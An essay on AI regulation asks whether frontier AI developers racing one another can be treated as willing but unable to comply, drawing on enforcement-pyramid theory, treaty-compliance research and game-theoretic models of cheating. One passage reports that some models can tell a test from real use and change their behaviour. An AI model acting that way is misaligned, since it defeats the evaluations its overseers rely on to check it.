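# Does treating frontier AI developers as willing but unable to comply hold up when they are racing?

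## Why firms break rules, and how regulators choose a response

To get firms to comply with the law, regulators have to find breaches and then decide how to respond. Choosing the response is often the harder part, because firms break rules for different reasons, and a remedy that suits one kind of breach can make another worse.

Suppose the law requires a company that builds advanced AI models to test every new model before release for the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The company releases a model, and the regulator finds no test result. Perhaps nobody on the staff knew how to run the test, or the testing software failed on the new model. Or perhaps the company had both the people and the software, but its managers decided it would lose too many customers if it delayed the release by three weeks. The two cases look much alike from outside, but an official who thinks the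 company lacked the skill will send guidance and wait, while one who suspects a deliberate choice will open an investigation and consider a fine.

Frontier developers, or labs, are companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and there are few others because the computing power alone costs more than most firms could raise. Together, laws in Europe and the United States now place three main duties on these developers. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they will test for severe risks and what they will do when they find them, assess the risks of their own models, and report serious incidents. These duties rely heavily on the developer, which writes the framework, runs the tests and is usually the first to learn that something has gone wrong.

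Frontier developers also race one another, meaning that the reward for being first is so large that each firm has a reason to trade safety for speed. Milder competition already troubles regulators elsewhere. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) points out that competitive pressure often shapes corporate behaviour more than anything the regulator does. The question is whether a regulator can soundly assume that frontier developers want to obey the rules but cannot, when each stands to gain so much by getting ahead of the others.

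A regulator who sees frontier AI developers as willing but unable to comply will follow what scholars call a capacity-building model, offering them guidance, training and help. The rival deterrence model is based on the view that firms comply when they expect the penalty for a breach to exceed the gain.

### Complying is not the same as being safe

In *Reducing the Risk of Policy Failure*, a report for the OECD, Parker (2000) defines compliance as obedience to regulations by the people or firms they cover. She adds that even full compliance can fail to achieve a rule's purpose, for instance when the rule prescribes an ineffective technology.

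The gap matters a good deal for AI, and "willing but unable" is a claim about compliance only. A lab could run every test the law requires, file every report on time and still release a dangerous model because the tests measured the wrong thing. Another lab could take great care over safety and miss a filing deadline. A clean compliance record is therefore weak evidence that a lab's models are harmless, and a large safety research budget doesn't reveal much about its attitude to a particular rule.

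### Three reasons for breaking a rule

Robert Kagan and John Scholz gave the best-known account of why firms break rules, based on interviews in the late 1970s with American inspectors and company managers. They described three images of the offending firm, each with its own remedy.

The amoral calculator breaks a rule when it expects to profit from doing so. A lab of this type skips the weapons test because the expected fine is smaller than the expected revenue from an early release. The remedy is deterrence, which means inspecting often enough and setting penalties high enough that the expected fine exceeds that revenue.

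The political citizen is generally inclined to obey the law but objects to this rule, perhaps because its managers think the test measures nothing useful. Kagan and Scholz recommended negotiating with such firms. The inspector explains the rule, listens to the objection and, if it is a good one, adjusts what the agency demands.

The organisationally incompetent firm intends to comply but fails. Its managers do not know the rule, do not supervise the people who should carry it out, or have never set up systems to catch omissions. The inspector should act as a consultant and teach.

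An agency that responds to every breach according to one of these images will do harm when the breach has a different cause. Gunningham (2015), in *Compliance, Enforcement, and Regulatory Excellence*, reviews later research that supports this. Advice and persuasion help firms that are willing to comply but can "prove disastrous" with those that are not, and the better firms may slacken too if lawbreakers go unpunished. Deterrence works better on rational firms than on incompetent ones, and careless use of it can provoke organised resistance.

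The three types probably describe individual breaches better than they describe companies. Baldwin and Black note that later empirical work has cast doubt on whether the reasons for non-compliance are distinct. Fieldwork by the criminologist John Braithwaite, which he and the legal scholar Ian Ayres drew on in *Responsive Regulation* (1992), suggests why. Inspectors described companies that behaved like unscrupulous profit-makers one month and responsible citizens the next, sometimes because a different manager was on duty. One nursing-home administrator sincerely cared and wept when her care was criticized, but she also ran the home like a dictator. An AI lab could easily be as mixed, with a safety team that wants to run the test and a product team that wants to release the model.

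### Willing or unwilling, able or unable

According to Parker, a firm complies only if it knows and understands the rule, is willing to follow it, and is able to follow it. If knowledge counts as part of ability, as it does in the usual meaning of "willing but unable", firms can be placed in a two-by-two grid by whether they are willing and whether they are able.

| | Able | Unable |
|---|---|---|
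| Willing | Complies, apart from occasional slips. Routine checks are enough. | "Willing but unable": the organisationally incompetent firm. Calls for guidance, training and time. |
| Unwilling | The amoral calculator, who calls for deterrence, and the political citizen, who calls for negotiation. | Lacks both the will and the means. Help alone would leave it able and still unwilling. |

The capacity-building model can do most damage when a firm is unwilling as well as unable to comply, a case that gets little attention. Parker and Nielsen observe in *Compliance* that money, technical know-how and good management make a firm more able to comply, but also more able to evade the rules or fight the regulator over what they mean. Training an unwilling firm may therefore produce a more skilful opponent. The case for helping labs depends at least as much on their being willing to comply as on their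 being unable to.

Time further complicates the line between the two columns. Parker and Nielsen offer regulators a checklist of fourteen questions about why a group does or does not comply. Time and money appear under motives, where the question is whether firms think compliance takes too much of them, and again under capacity, where the question is whether firms have enough of them. This overlap hardly matters for a small bakery with a new hygiene rule, but it matters a great deal for a racing lab. The lab may be telling the truth when it says it had no time to finish a test before release, but it also chose the release date. Before accepting that the lab was unable to comply, a regulator would want to know whether another month would have been enough, and who decided against taking it.

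### The enforcement pyramid

An official who must work out why each breach happened before acting will often guess wrong. Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme avoids much of this problem because the regulator bases its next step on how the firm behaves. They drew the scheme as a pyramid, with the mildest response at the base, where most cases should begin and end, and the harshest at the tip. The width of each layer shows its share of all enforcement activity.

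In Ayres and Braithwaite's main example, the regulator first tries persuasion. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes a civil fine, then brings a criminal prosecution. Next it shuts the plant or suspends the firm's licence for a time, and finally it revokes the licence. For the missed weapons test, an official would first ask the lab what went wrong and agree a date for the test. If the date passed with no result, the regulator would issue a formal warning, then a fine, and so on up to an order, where the law allows one, to withdraw the model or leave the business. Ayres and Braithwaite insisted on having several steps but not on these particular ones, which will differ between industries. They wanted several because a regulator whose only penalty is closure can seldom use it, and firms know this.

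Regulators have several reasons to start with persuasion, even for a serious breach. Punishment takes more resources, and a mining inspectorate that prefers it will spend more time in court than in mines. Punishment also encourages firms to look for loopholes, which officials then try to close with ever more detailed rules. Ayres and Braithwaite thought persuasion especially necessary in industries where technology changes faster than anyone can rewrite the regulations, and few industries, if any, seem to fit that description better than AI. Persuasion also gets inspectors more information, because people tell friendly inspectors things they would not tell inspectors who act like police. In American and Australian nursing homes, a member of staff gave the inspection team a useful tip at nearly every inspection. Such information matters a lot when the company holds nearly all the relevant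 knowledge.

Their remaining reason is goodwill: people who are willing to comply feel insulted when they are treated as crooks, and they stop trying. In the nursing-home research, managers often agreed to expensive improvements in places where the authorities never prosecuted anyone, explaining that it was the law or that the inspector was right about what residents needed. *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics* (Braithwaite, 2005) also cites a study by Paternoster and Simpson of business students' intentions to commit corporate crimes. Where students held personal moral codes, those codes predicted compliance better than the threat of sanctions did, though sanctions also mattered.

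This evidence shows that a sense of duty motivates some business people some of the time. It does not show how many, and Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledge that their data cannot estimate how common each motive is. The students also were not running a company with a rival close behind.

### Tit-for-tat

The rule for moving up and down the pyramid is tit-for-tat, which Scholz brought into the study of regulation from game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. The regulator cooperates for as long as the firm does, punishes promptly when the firm cheats, and cooperates again once the firm returns to compliance. Starting with cooperation secures its benefits with every firm that is also willing to cooperate, and quick retaliation means that a persistent cheat exploits the regulator's trust only once. Forgiveness gives an offender a reason to return to compliance. The rule is also simple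 enough for a firm to recognise and plan around.

Scholz assumes that firms want only to keep their regulatory costs down, and recommends opening with cooperation because of the payoffs on each side. Braithwaite reached the same advice by interviewing managers who often did care about doing right. So a regulator can begin with persuasion without believing that labs are willing to comply. But under the capacity-building model, the regulator keeps helping even when the help produces no result, which makes sense only if labs really are willing.

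Ayres and Braithwaite concede that persuasion fails against a determined profit-maximiser whom the regulator will meet only once. Gunningham finds tit-for-tat best suited to firms that deal with their regulator often, but describes the evidence for it as qualified and says it changes firms' behaviour more than their attitudes. Frontier developers seem well suited to it, at least in how often they could be inspected, because they are few, large and easy to find, and only staffing would limit a regulator's visits.

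Punishment higher up the pyramid also influences firms that have done nothing wrong. Chester Bowles, who worked at the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War, concluded that 20 per cent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally, 5 per cent would try to evade it, and the other 75 per cent would probably comply if the threat to punish the 5 per cent was credible. The 75 per cent are conditional compliers, meaning they will bear the cost of a rule if they expect their rivals to bear it too. Coglianese (2024), in *Revisiting Bowles's Aphorism*, writes that regulators have worked on some version of this assumption for decades, and argues that better compliance takes more than going after a few "bad apples". Bowles's figures were one official's impression of a whole wartime economy. In an industry with only a handful of leading firms, a single lab that skips a test and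 goes unpunished is a sizeable part of the market, and all its competitors can see that it went unpunished.

Ayres and Braithwaite also drew a second pyramid, for whole industries. It begins with self-regulation. If that fails, the state moves to enforced self-regulation, in which firms write their own rules, and a public body approves them and enforces them if the firms don't. The top two levels are direct government rules, first with discretion over punishment and then without it. A law that makes a lab publish a safety framework and then holds the lab to it is close to the second level, although the lab may not need approval for the framework.

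### When the firm still cannot comply

The original pyramid barely covered firms that try to comply but fail. Braithwaite later revised it by attaching an assumption about the firm to each level. At the base, the regulator assumes the firm is virtuous and relies on dialogue, including restorative justice, in which the offender and those affected work out how to repair the harm. In the middle, the regulator assumes the firm is a rational actor and uses penalties to deter it. At the top, the regulator assumes the firm is incompetent or irrational and incapacitates it, which means taking away its ability to do the harmful thing.

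Kagan and Scholz had prescribed teaching for incompetence, but Braithwaite places it at the top of the pyramid of sanctions. He reasons that when both dialogue and penalties have failed, perhaps the most common explanation is that management lacks the competence to comply, which a fine cannot supply. In his example, the manager of a nuclear power plant lacks the engineering knowledge for the job. The manager has to be removed, and if the company's whole management system is not up to the task, the company must lose its licence to run the plant. Braithwaite would still start with dialogue, and help is appropriate at that stage, but it does not continue indefinitely. Gunningham describes how responsive regulation came to include a "pyramid of supports" beside the pyramid of sanctions, with praise and rewards for firms that improve.

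How soon the regulator reaches the top level depends on how one reads Braithwaite's scheme. He presents the levels as a sequence, so the regulator discovers incompetence when penalties fail. Baldwin and Black read him as asking the regulator to judge the firm's motives and capacity after the opening negotiation and choose the level accordingly, which could bring an incompetent firm to the top much sooner. Going through the levels in order might mean a few more months of poor record-keeping at a nursing home, but it could mean several untested models from a lab that releases a more capable one every few months. Some critics of the pyramid would start higher up wherever the possible harm is catastrophic. On either reading, a lab that still could not run the weapons test after guidance, warnings and fines would have to stop releasing the models that need it, even if it sincerely wanted to comply.

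## The case that AI labs are willing but unable, premise by premise

The capacity-building model depends on an argument about why firms break rules. Applied to frontier AI developers, it has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Labs broadly want to meet safety rules.
2. When they fail, the cause is mainly missing knowledge, immature methods or unclear rules.
3. Guidance, training and technical help remove those causes.

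Conclusion: regulators should mainly build labs' capacity to comply.

The word "mainly" makes the argument harder to refute than it looks, because one lab cheating once does not disprove it. But the industry is very small. The people who drafted the safety rules in the EU's code of practice for AI wrote in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu that they had assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, so two or three unwilling companies would weaken the argument considerably.

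### Do labs want to comply?

The clearest evidence that labs want to comply is that many have volunteered to. In July 2025 the European Commission published its voluntary code of practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. The Commission's list of signatories, which AI for Less Suffering reproduces, includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice also get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance in other ways, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A lab that cared only about its costs might sign for those reasons alone. A better test of willingness is what a lab does when a safety duty delays a profitable release, and some labs have weakened or dropped promises at that point.

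Research on treaties offers a more general reason to expect willingness. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) explains why governments might tend to keep their agreements, and much of the explanation would apply to a large company. Decisions take time and staff, so an organisation follows rules out of routine instead of weighing up whether to obey each time one applies. Anyone inside who wants to break a rule openly has to win over colleagues who don't. Governments also help write the treaties that bind them, so the terms usually suit them to some extent. The EU code came about in a similar way. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said AI stakeholders had co-designed it and that it was "aligned with their needs".

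Chayes and Chayes treated the claim that governments generally comply as a working assumption. They wrote that nobody could verify it by counting, and they adopted it because it helps people who are trying to improve compliance. The first premise is much the same kind of assumption about labs. It may give an official a good way to open a conversation, but that isn't evidence that labs will obey an expensive rule.

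### What labs may not know how to do

The second premise has more evidence behind it, because the science of testing AI models is young and often unreliable. The International AI Safety Report 2026, prepared by more than a hundred experts, found that current tests often fail to predict how a model will perform in the real world. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a post on the OECD's AI site, says this happens when models produce inflated test results or when test conditions differ from those of real use. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), some models can also tell a test from real use and change their behaviour in response. That makes it harder to check whether a model behaves as its developers intend (alignment).

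These problems make it hard for a lab to be sure that a model is safe. Whether they also make it hard to comply depends on what the rule requires. If the law required a lab to prove that its model could not help anyone make a weapon, immature methods might make compliance impossible. But a lab can obey a rule to run the best available test and report the result, even if that test is poor.

The EU code is closer to the second kind of rule. It requires at least "state-of-the-art" elicitation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). Elicitation means drawing out everything a model can do, so that a test does not understate its abilities. The code also makes an allowance for inability. Labs must have independent outsiders test their models, but the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki describes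 an exemption for a lab that cannot appoint a qualified evaluator.

Unclear wording gives labs a better excuse. The meaning of "state-of-the-art" changes whenever someone finds a better method. The code also calls for tests that match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model, and honest experts could disagree about what those abilities are. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models, so labs presumably had even less to go on before July 2025.

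Some vagueness is probably unavoidable. Scholz (1997), in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, points out that a rule that strikes the right balance for a whole country will be too strict in some places and too lax in others. He also describes firms that could comply but fail to because they have not noticed the problem.

Scholz began his career believing that the deterrence model explained most of what firms do. His research with Wayne Gray on OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, did not quite fit that model. Safety improved after inspections that ended in a penalty, but the size of the penalty made little difference, at least within the range that agencies normally impose. Scholz's explanation is that busy managers deal with whatever is most urgent and settle for good-enough solutions, while unnoticed risks elsewhere in the plant grow beyond what they would accept. A penalty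 draws their attention to the hazard, and they fix it because accidents are expensive. Managers are most likely to miss a risk when the warning signs are rare and hard to interpret, as they are for infrequent but very damaging accidents.

Severe AI risks fit that description well, but the explanation may not apply to labs. The managers in the OSHA study acted because an accident would have cost their own firms money. If someone built a weapon with a model's help, most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. A lab whose safety framework names biological weapons as a risk can also hardly claim to have overlooked them, although it might overlook something smaller, such as a change engineers made to the model after the last test. The OSHA finding also complicates the case for regulators who mainly help firms comply, because a penalty caught the managers' attention.

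### What a regulator could teach a lab

Help works best when rules are unclear, because a regulator can explain what it wants. The code's drafters asked for continuing guidance on how to comply from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models.

Regulators can also pass good methods from one firm to another, a benefit of inspection that Scholz thinks people underrate. An agency that deals with many firms can see patterns of harm that no single victim could, and can speed up the spread of better ways to prevent it. AI companies may well have methods to pass on, since the Future of Life Institute compares what eight of them report about elicitation and records at least some tests that varied how much computing power the model could use. When one company reports a method, an official can ask the others why they do not use it, though commercial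 secrecy might prevent the official from explaining how it works.

A regulator has much less to offer when no method exists. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicts that much of the most advanced evaluation work will always happen inside the leading companies, and argues that governments must develop their own testing skills to audit them. For some time, the regulator may therefore be learning from the labs. The regulator could still pay for research, but that is slower than teaching an existing method and would not help a lab with a release due next month.

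Weak incentives may also explain some of this ignorance. Scholz observes that people usually discover how to make money from an innovation long before anyone discovers the harm it does. Knowledge about the harm is often a public good, which everyone can use no matter who paid for it, so too little of it gets produced. The remedies he mentions, approval before sale (which the United States requires for prescription drugs) and the threat of large lawsuits, give firms a reason to find out. If labs know too little about testing because they have had too little reason to learn, lessons from a regulator will not give them more reason.

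### The same dispute about treaties

Scholars of international relations have debated a very similar question about governments. Chayes and Chayes believed that governments seldom set out to break a treaty and traced most apparent breaches to three other causes.

Chayes and Chayes blamed some noncompliance on ambiguity. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union required certain radars to be on the edge of the national territory but didn't define how wide the edge was. They also blamed limited capacity. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only about half of the members had fully reported how much of the chemicals they used. Most of the others were developing countries that lacked the expertise to collect the figures. Chayes and Chayes also pointed to time lags, because a treaty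 may require changes to a whole economy, and a check made too early will find many countries falling short.

They treated these causes as defences in the legal sense, which a government can use only if it has acted in good faith. Their radar example shows why good faith matters. The Soviet Union built some radars as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, which was arguably allowed. The United States did not react, and the Soviet Union then built another about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Some observers thought the lack of reaction had encouraged it. A government or a company can use an unclear rule to find out how much it can get away with.

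Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, objected to drawing lessons from high rates of compliance with treaties. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals by 75 per cent has harmed her district's orchestras. She counts the mistakes at concerts, finds no more than in a neighbouring district that kept its rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks the possibility that her orchestras have switched to easier music. Similarly, governments rarely spend years negotiating a treaty they expect everyone to break, so high compliance may only mean that most treaties require little.

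Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes governments depart a long way from what they would have done without it. They argue that deeper treaties need stronger punishments, and illustrate this with two countries that both start with tariffs of 100 per cent. Each would benefit if both cut their tariffs, but would benefit more if only the other did. The threat that holds the deal together is that if one cheats, both go back to high tariffs for a time. The condition for the deal to survive can be written as:

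G ≤ L × (δ + δ² + … + δᵀ)

G is what a country gains by cheating once, L is what it loses in each period of punishment, and T is the number of those periods. The discount factor δ, which Downs and colleagues set at 0.95, makes later losses count for less. As the agreed cut gets deeper, G grows faster than L, so the punishment has to last longer. In their example, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs a threat of two periods of punishment. Even if punishment lasted for ever, the sum in brackets would reach only 19, and the threat could support a cut of at most about 37 per cent. The figures depend on the payoffs they chose, but deeper cuts would need longer punishment wherever the gain from cheating grows faster than the benefits of the deal.

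Downs and colleagues also looked at treaties that governments had broken. Members of several international fisheries agreements ignored their catch limits for years. Monitoring catches is expensive, so lack of capacity explained some of this, but many of the worst offenders were developed countries that could have paid for monitoring but saw little reason to restrain their own fishermen while others went on overfishing.

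The case of oil tankers supports both sides. Until 1978, international rules limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. New rules then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and owners complied almost perfectly, although the tanks were expensive and took up cargo space. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. But inspectors could also check for the tanks much more easily than they could catch a tanker discharging oil, so we can't tell from this case how much of the improvement came from the penalty and how much from easier inspection.

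For labs, the argument about depth deserves the most weight. A duty to publish a safety framework takes up some staff time and causes a lab a little embarrassment, but a lab required to hold back its best model for three months while a rival releases one could lose a large part of its market. Good compliance with the first duty is therefore weak evidence of what the lab would do under the second.

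### Why the EU uses both

Tallberg (2002) studied how the EU gets member governments to follow its laws in *Paths to Compliance*, and found that help and punishment worked best together. The European Commission starts with money, advice and extra time. If it suspects a breach, it talks to the government informally, which clears up misunderstandings. The next steps are a formal notice, a written legal opinion and, finally, a case at the European Court of Justice. Between 1978 and 2000 the Commission sent 15,577 formal notices to the twelve governments in Tallberg's table but referred only 1,737 cases to the court, about 11 per cent.

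We can't tell from those figures whether the help or the threats did more, because governments faced both at once. Better evidence comes from 1993, when the EU allowed its court to fine governments that ignored its judgments. Until then, those governments risked only another court case, and the number of ignored judgments kept growing. After the change, governments began to work through the backlog, including an eleven-year-old judgment in a French case. From 1997 to 2000 the Commission proposed fines in 21 cases, and the court had to impose a fine in only one.

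Tallberg's evidence includes both kinds of breach. Finland fell behind partly because the semi-autonomous Åland Islands could make their own laws. When Finland found a way to deal with this, proceedings against it fell from 290 in 1996 to 44 in 1999. Spanish authorities, by contrast, refused to carry out air pollution rules because upgrading their system would have cost too much. Germany had no such trouble with the same rules, which already followed the German approach.

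Governments liked to blame their breaches on things beyond their control, so Tallberg needed a way to separate incapacity from preference. He counted a breach as a failure of capacity only if the central government could not secure compliance by its own decision. If a government said it was "unable" to comply because an interest group was pressing it, but still had the final say, he counted the breach as a preference. Under this definition, a lab that fails to comply because it ran out of time before its own launch date has chosen not to comply.

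### From governments to companies

Labs have fewer excuses than governments in most respects. When two governments disagree about what a treaty means, often no court can force a settlement. A company has to accept a court's decision, so it can claim that a rule is unclear only until the court has ruled. Many treaties also require governments to control other people, such as drivers and power station operators, while a lab mostly has to control its own staff and models.

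Poor countries and frontier AI developers differ even more in what they can afford. A poor country may not have the money for the scientists and officials a treaty requires. But for a company that can afford to build frontier models, compliance would be a small fraction of the total cost, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

Chayes and Chayes also distinguish duties that require a government to do something difficult, such as dismantling nuclear weapons safely, from duties that only require it to refrain. Any government, however poor, can refrain from testing a nuclear bomb in the atmosphere. Similarly, nobody may yet be able to run a fully reliable weapons test on an AI model, but every lab can hold back a model it hasn't tested. A lab that cannot run the test can therefore plead inability if the law requires the test itself, but not if the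 law says "no release without a valid test", because it can comply by waiting.

The argument about depth applies less neatly to companies, because they can't choose their laws the way governments choose treaties. It fits the EU code fairly well, since AI stakeholders helped write it and developers decide whether to sign. Companies can also lobby for mild laws, in which case a good compliance record may again reflect rules that were easy to follow.

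### One missed test, three explanations

The hardest problem for the second premise is that a rich company can buy much of its ability to comply. It can hire more testers, rent more computing power or allow another month. Some inability is given, meaning that the company could not have removed it in time. The rest is chosen, because the company decided not to spend the money or time. Three versions of the missed weapons test show the difference.

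In one version, no valid testing method exists. The new model detects the test and behaves differently in it, and nobody knows how to prevent this. The testers have tried everything they can think of, and tell the regulator they could not get a result they trust.

In another, a method exists but takes three weeks. Managers set the launch date months ago, and the testers received the finished model late, with only four days left. They worked through the weekend but did not finish. They too tell the regulator, just as honestly, that they could not get a result they trust.

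Or the testers finished on time and found that the model gave useful help with a weapon. Managers decided that the result was probably a false alarm and released the model anyway, and nobody put the result in the file.

The lab that has no valid test method and the lab that had only four days for testing can look the same from outside. Both have sincere staff, an unfinished test and a technical explanation. An inspector could start to tell them apart by checking whether any other company has run a valid test on a similar model, although this lab may not have had access to a rival's secret method. The inspector could also ask the testers how much time they had needed, and ask for evidence of when managers set the launch date. A suppressed result is easier to recognise once an inspector has the lab's internal records. If the inspector doesn't have them, the lab can say that the test was inconclusive,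 which is easy to believe because the science is so poor.

More time or money would fix only the second failure. The lab with four days would have gotten its result if it had had another month, or a larger team that started earlier. The lab with no method would have spent the extra month producing results it could not trust. The lab that set its result aside already had what it needed to act on that result, but was unwilling to.

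Training would therefore do little in any of these three cases. If there is no method, somebody has to do the research, and the regulator has to decide whether the lab may release its model in the meantime. The testers who had four days knew how to run the test, so the regulator needs to change the managers' decision about the launch date, perhaps with a penalty or a rule against launching before the test is complete. The regulator needs to investigate the suppressed result. Guidance would help a fourth lab, one that misread the rule or had never heard of a method its rivals were using, and the argument for capacity-building holds only if most breaches are of that sort.

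Whether a lab's inability counts as given or chosen also depends on the date considered. A lab that truly had no method in June may have had none because it spent very little on testing research the year before. In that case, its inability was given by June but resulted partly from an earlier choice. The lab may also have been waiting for a competitor to pay for research that everyone could then use.

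### A proposal that does not assume willingness

In *From Principles to Rules*, one of the leading proposals for regulating frontier AI, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) accept much of the second premise. They recommend that governments start with broad principles, such as reducing risk to an acceptable level, and leave labs to work out how to meet them. Detailed rules can come later. Several of the seven assumptions they list behind this advice would also fit the case for capacity-building: the risks are poorly understood, many safety practices are at an early stage, and regulators have limited expertise and information.

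Another premise is that labs are best placed to invent better safety practices, since they employ many of the leading safety researchers, pay much higher salaries than other research institutions and can give their staff full access to the models. This counts partly against the view that labs are unable to comply. If the people most likely to solve a testing problem already work at the labs, how fast they solve it depends partly on how many of them the labs assign to it.

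Schuett and colleagues are much more doubtful about willingness. They assume that developers' incentives "are not aligned with the public interest", because competition will probably push labs to spend too little on safety. This falls short of assuming that labs are unwilling, since a lab with bad incentives might still obey the law. But the proposal does not rely on their goodwill either. They want regulators and independent third parties to watch labs closely, and regulators to have powers to investigate and to correct bad practice. A lab might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a new system is safe enough, before releasing the system. They also suggest that some regulators might work permanently in the labs' offices.

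They do call urgently for capacity-building, but for regulators rather than labs. They think it is much easier to check whether a lab's safety practices are good enough than to write detailed rules for them, so a regulator could begin before it knew as much as the labs. They also assume that companies with millions of customers and market values in the billions can cope with some uncertainty about what the rules require. If so, a lab that finds a principle unclear has the means to ask the regulator before launch.

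## How racing changes the incentive to comply

A lab that releases a model before its weapons test has finished mainly gains time on its rivals. Whether that gain is worth a breach depends on what the lab expects to lose afterwards. A regulator can use game theory to compare the gain with the loss without assuming anything about the lab's character, and so see how far it could count on cooperation even from a lab that cares only about profit.

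### The game between a firm and its regulator

*Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (Scholz, 1984) describes enforcement as a game that a firm and a regulator play many times. In each round, the firm complies or evades, and the regulator is flexible or strict. Neither knows the other's choice until the round is over.

Scholz drew two of the four possible outcomes from air pollution cases in California. In one district, a firm and the agency agreed on production changes that cost perhaps $2 million a year and cut emissions more than the legally required equipment would have. In another, a firm fought a similar rule in court, paid more than $3 million a year and cut its emissions less. He imagined the other two outcomes. A firm that misled a flexible agency might pay only $1 million, while one that cooperated and then had to install the required equipment as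 well might pay $4 million.

| Payoff to the firm | What happens | Scholz's polluter, cost per year | A lab, in arbitrary units |
|---|---|---|---|
| T (temptation) | The firm cheats a cooperative regulator | $1 million | 5 |
| R (reward) | Both cooperate | $2 million | 3 |
| P (punishment) | Strict enforcement meets minimal compliance | $3 million | 1 |
| S (sucker) | The firm complies fully and the regulator is strict anyway | $4 million | 0 |

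The firm would most like to evade a lenient regulator, then to comply with a lenient one, then to evade a strict one, and would least like to comply with a strict one. If the two sides met only once, the firm would do better by evading whether the regulator was strict or lenient, and the regulator would have a similar reason to be strict. The firm would therefore evade and the regulator would be strict, although both would prefer compliance and leniency.

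Repetition can rescue cooperation. Suppose one breach ends it for good, so that the regulator is strict in every later round and the firm does the minimum. A firm that cheats then gains T − R at once and loses R − P in each round after that. If w is the weight the firm puts on the next round compared with this one, cheating does not pay as long as:

T − R ≤ (R − P) × (w + w² + w³ + …)

This is the comparison that held the tariff treaty together, except that the punishment never stops. The sum in brackets equals w / (1 − w), and rearranging gives the lowest weight at which cooperation lasts:

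w ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

Scholz defined w as the ordinary discount a firm applies to future money multiplied by the chance that there will be another round. For his polluter, the threshold for w is 0.5. With capital costing about 20 per cent a year, he put w at 0.8 for an average industrial firm, well above the threshold. He ignored the chance that the game would stop because he thought it almost certain to continue for as long as the firm survived. A racing lab may be less certain that the game will continue.

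### What a race does to the sum

In this example, each round is one model release, and the lab has the payoffs in the table's last column. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real lab. The threshold for complying is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1), or 0.5, so a lab that weighs the next release 0.9 times as much as the current one will comply.

Suppose a race raises T to 9, because releasing three weeks early could win customers who would otherwise go to a rival. The threshold rises to 6/8, or 0.75, and the lab still complies. But suppose the lab also sees a 20 per cent chance in each round that the race will end, after which it will no longer care what the regulator does. Its effective weight falls to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is below the new threshold, so cooperation fails. Neither change would have been enough alone, because 0.72 is above the old threshold and 0.9 is above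 the new one.

Cheating gains the lab 6 units now but loses it 2 in each later round. At a weight of 0.72, those later losses are worth about 5.14 today, so an expected penalty of about 0.86 would offset the rest of the gain. That is only a seventh of the gain from cheating, because losing the regulator's cooperation still provides most of the deterrence. If the lab sees a one-in-five chance that a fine would survive in court, the fine must be about 4.3 to have the same effect. If the lab thinks the race has an even chance of ending in each round, the expected penalty itself must rise to about 4.4.

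The weakest assumption here is that the regulator stops mattering when the race ends. The winner will presumably still have to deal with it. If the lab expected strict enforcement to harm it even 7 per cent as much after the race as before, it would keep cooperating in this example without any fine. Racing therefore weakens the incentive to comply most when a lab believes that the winner will be too powerful to regulate, or that the losers will go out of business. Scholz made a similar point about firms close to bankruptcy, which care little about future rewards.

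Slow detection also weakens cooperation. Scholz treated a regulator's uncertainty about a firm as if it made each round longer, so a firm's weight falls from 0.8 to 0.64 if the agency takes two years, instead of one, to find out what the firm did. By the same reasoning, the lab's weight would fall from 0.72 to 0.52 if the regulator noticed a skipped test only after two releases.

Compliance is even harder to sustain when the regulator forgives. Under tit-for-tat, which restores cooperation once the lab returns to compliance, the lab could cheat in one round for 9, accept strict treatment in the next for 0, and then cheat again. It would average 4.5 a round against 3 for steady compliance, so it would not comply however much it valued the future. Scholz's game rules this out by assuming that alternating in this way never yields more than steady cooperation, but the assumption fails if the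 prize is large enough. Never forgiving would solve the problem but, as Scholz noted, would leave a blacklisted firm with no reason to reform. A penalty for each breach would also solve it, while letting the regulator keep forgiving.

The penalty has to be heavier for firms that do not comply than for those that do. In a hypothetical case based on workplace safety, Scholz calculated that lighter sanctions for cooperative firms would cut the threshold from 0.67 to 0.24. Raising sanctions by the same amount for every firm would not have this effect.

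### A race with no regulator

So far, this report has represented rivals only by a larger T. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the rivals directly but does not include a regulator.

In this model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ, and each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a team that wins with a safety level of 0.6 has a 40 per cent chance of causing one. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e is enmity, which ranges from 0, when a team does not mind who wins, to 1, when a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

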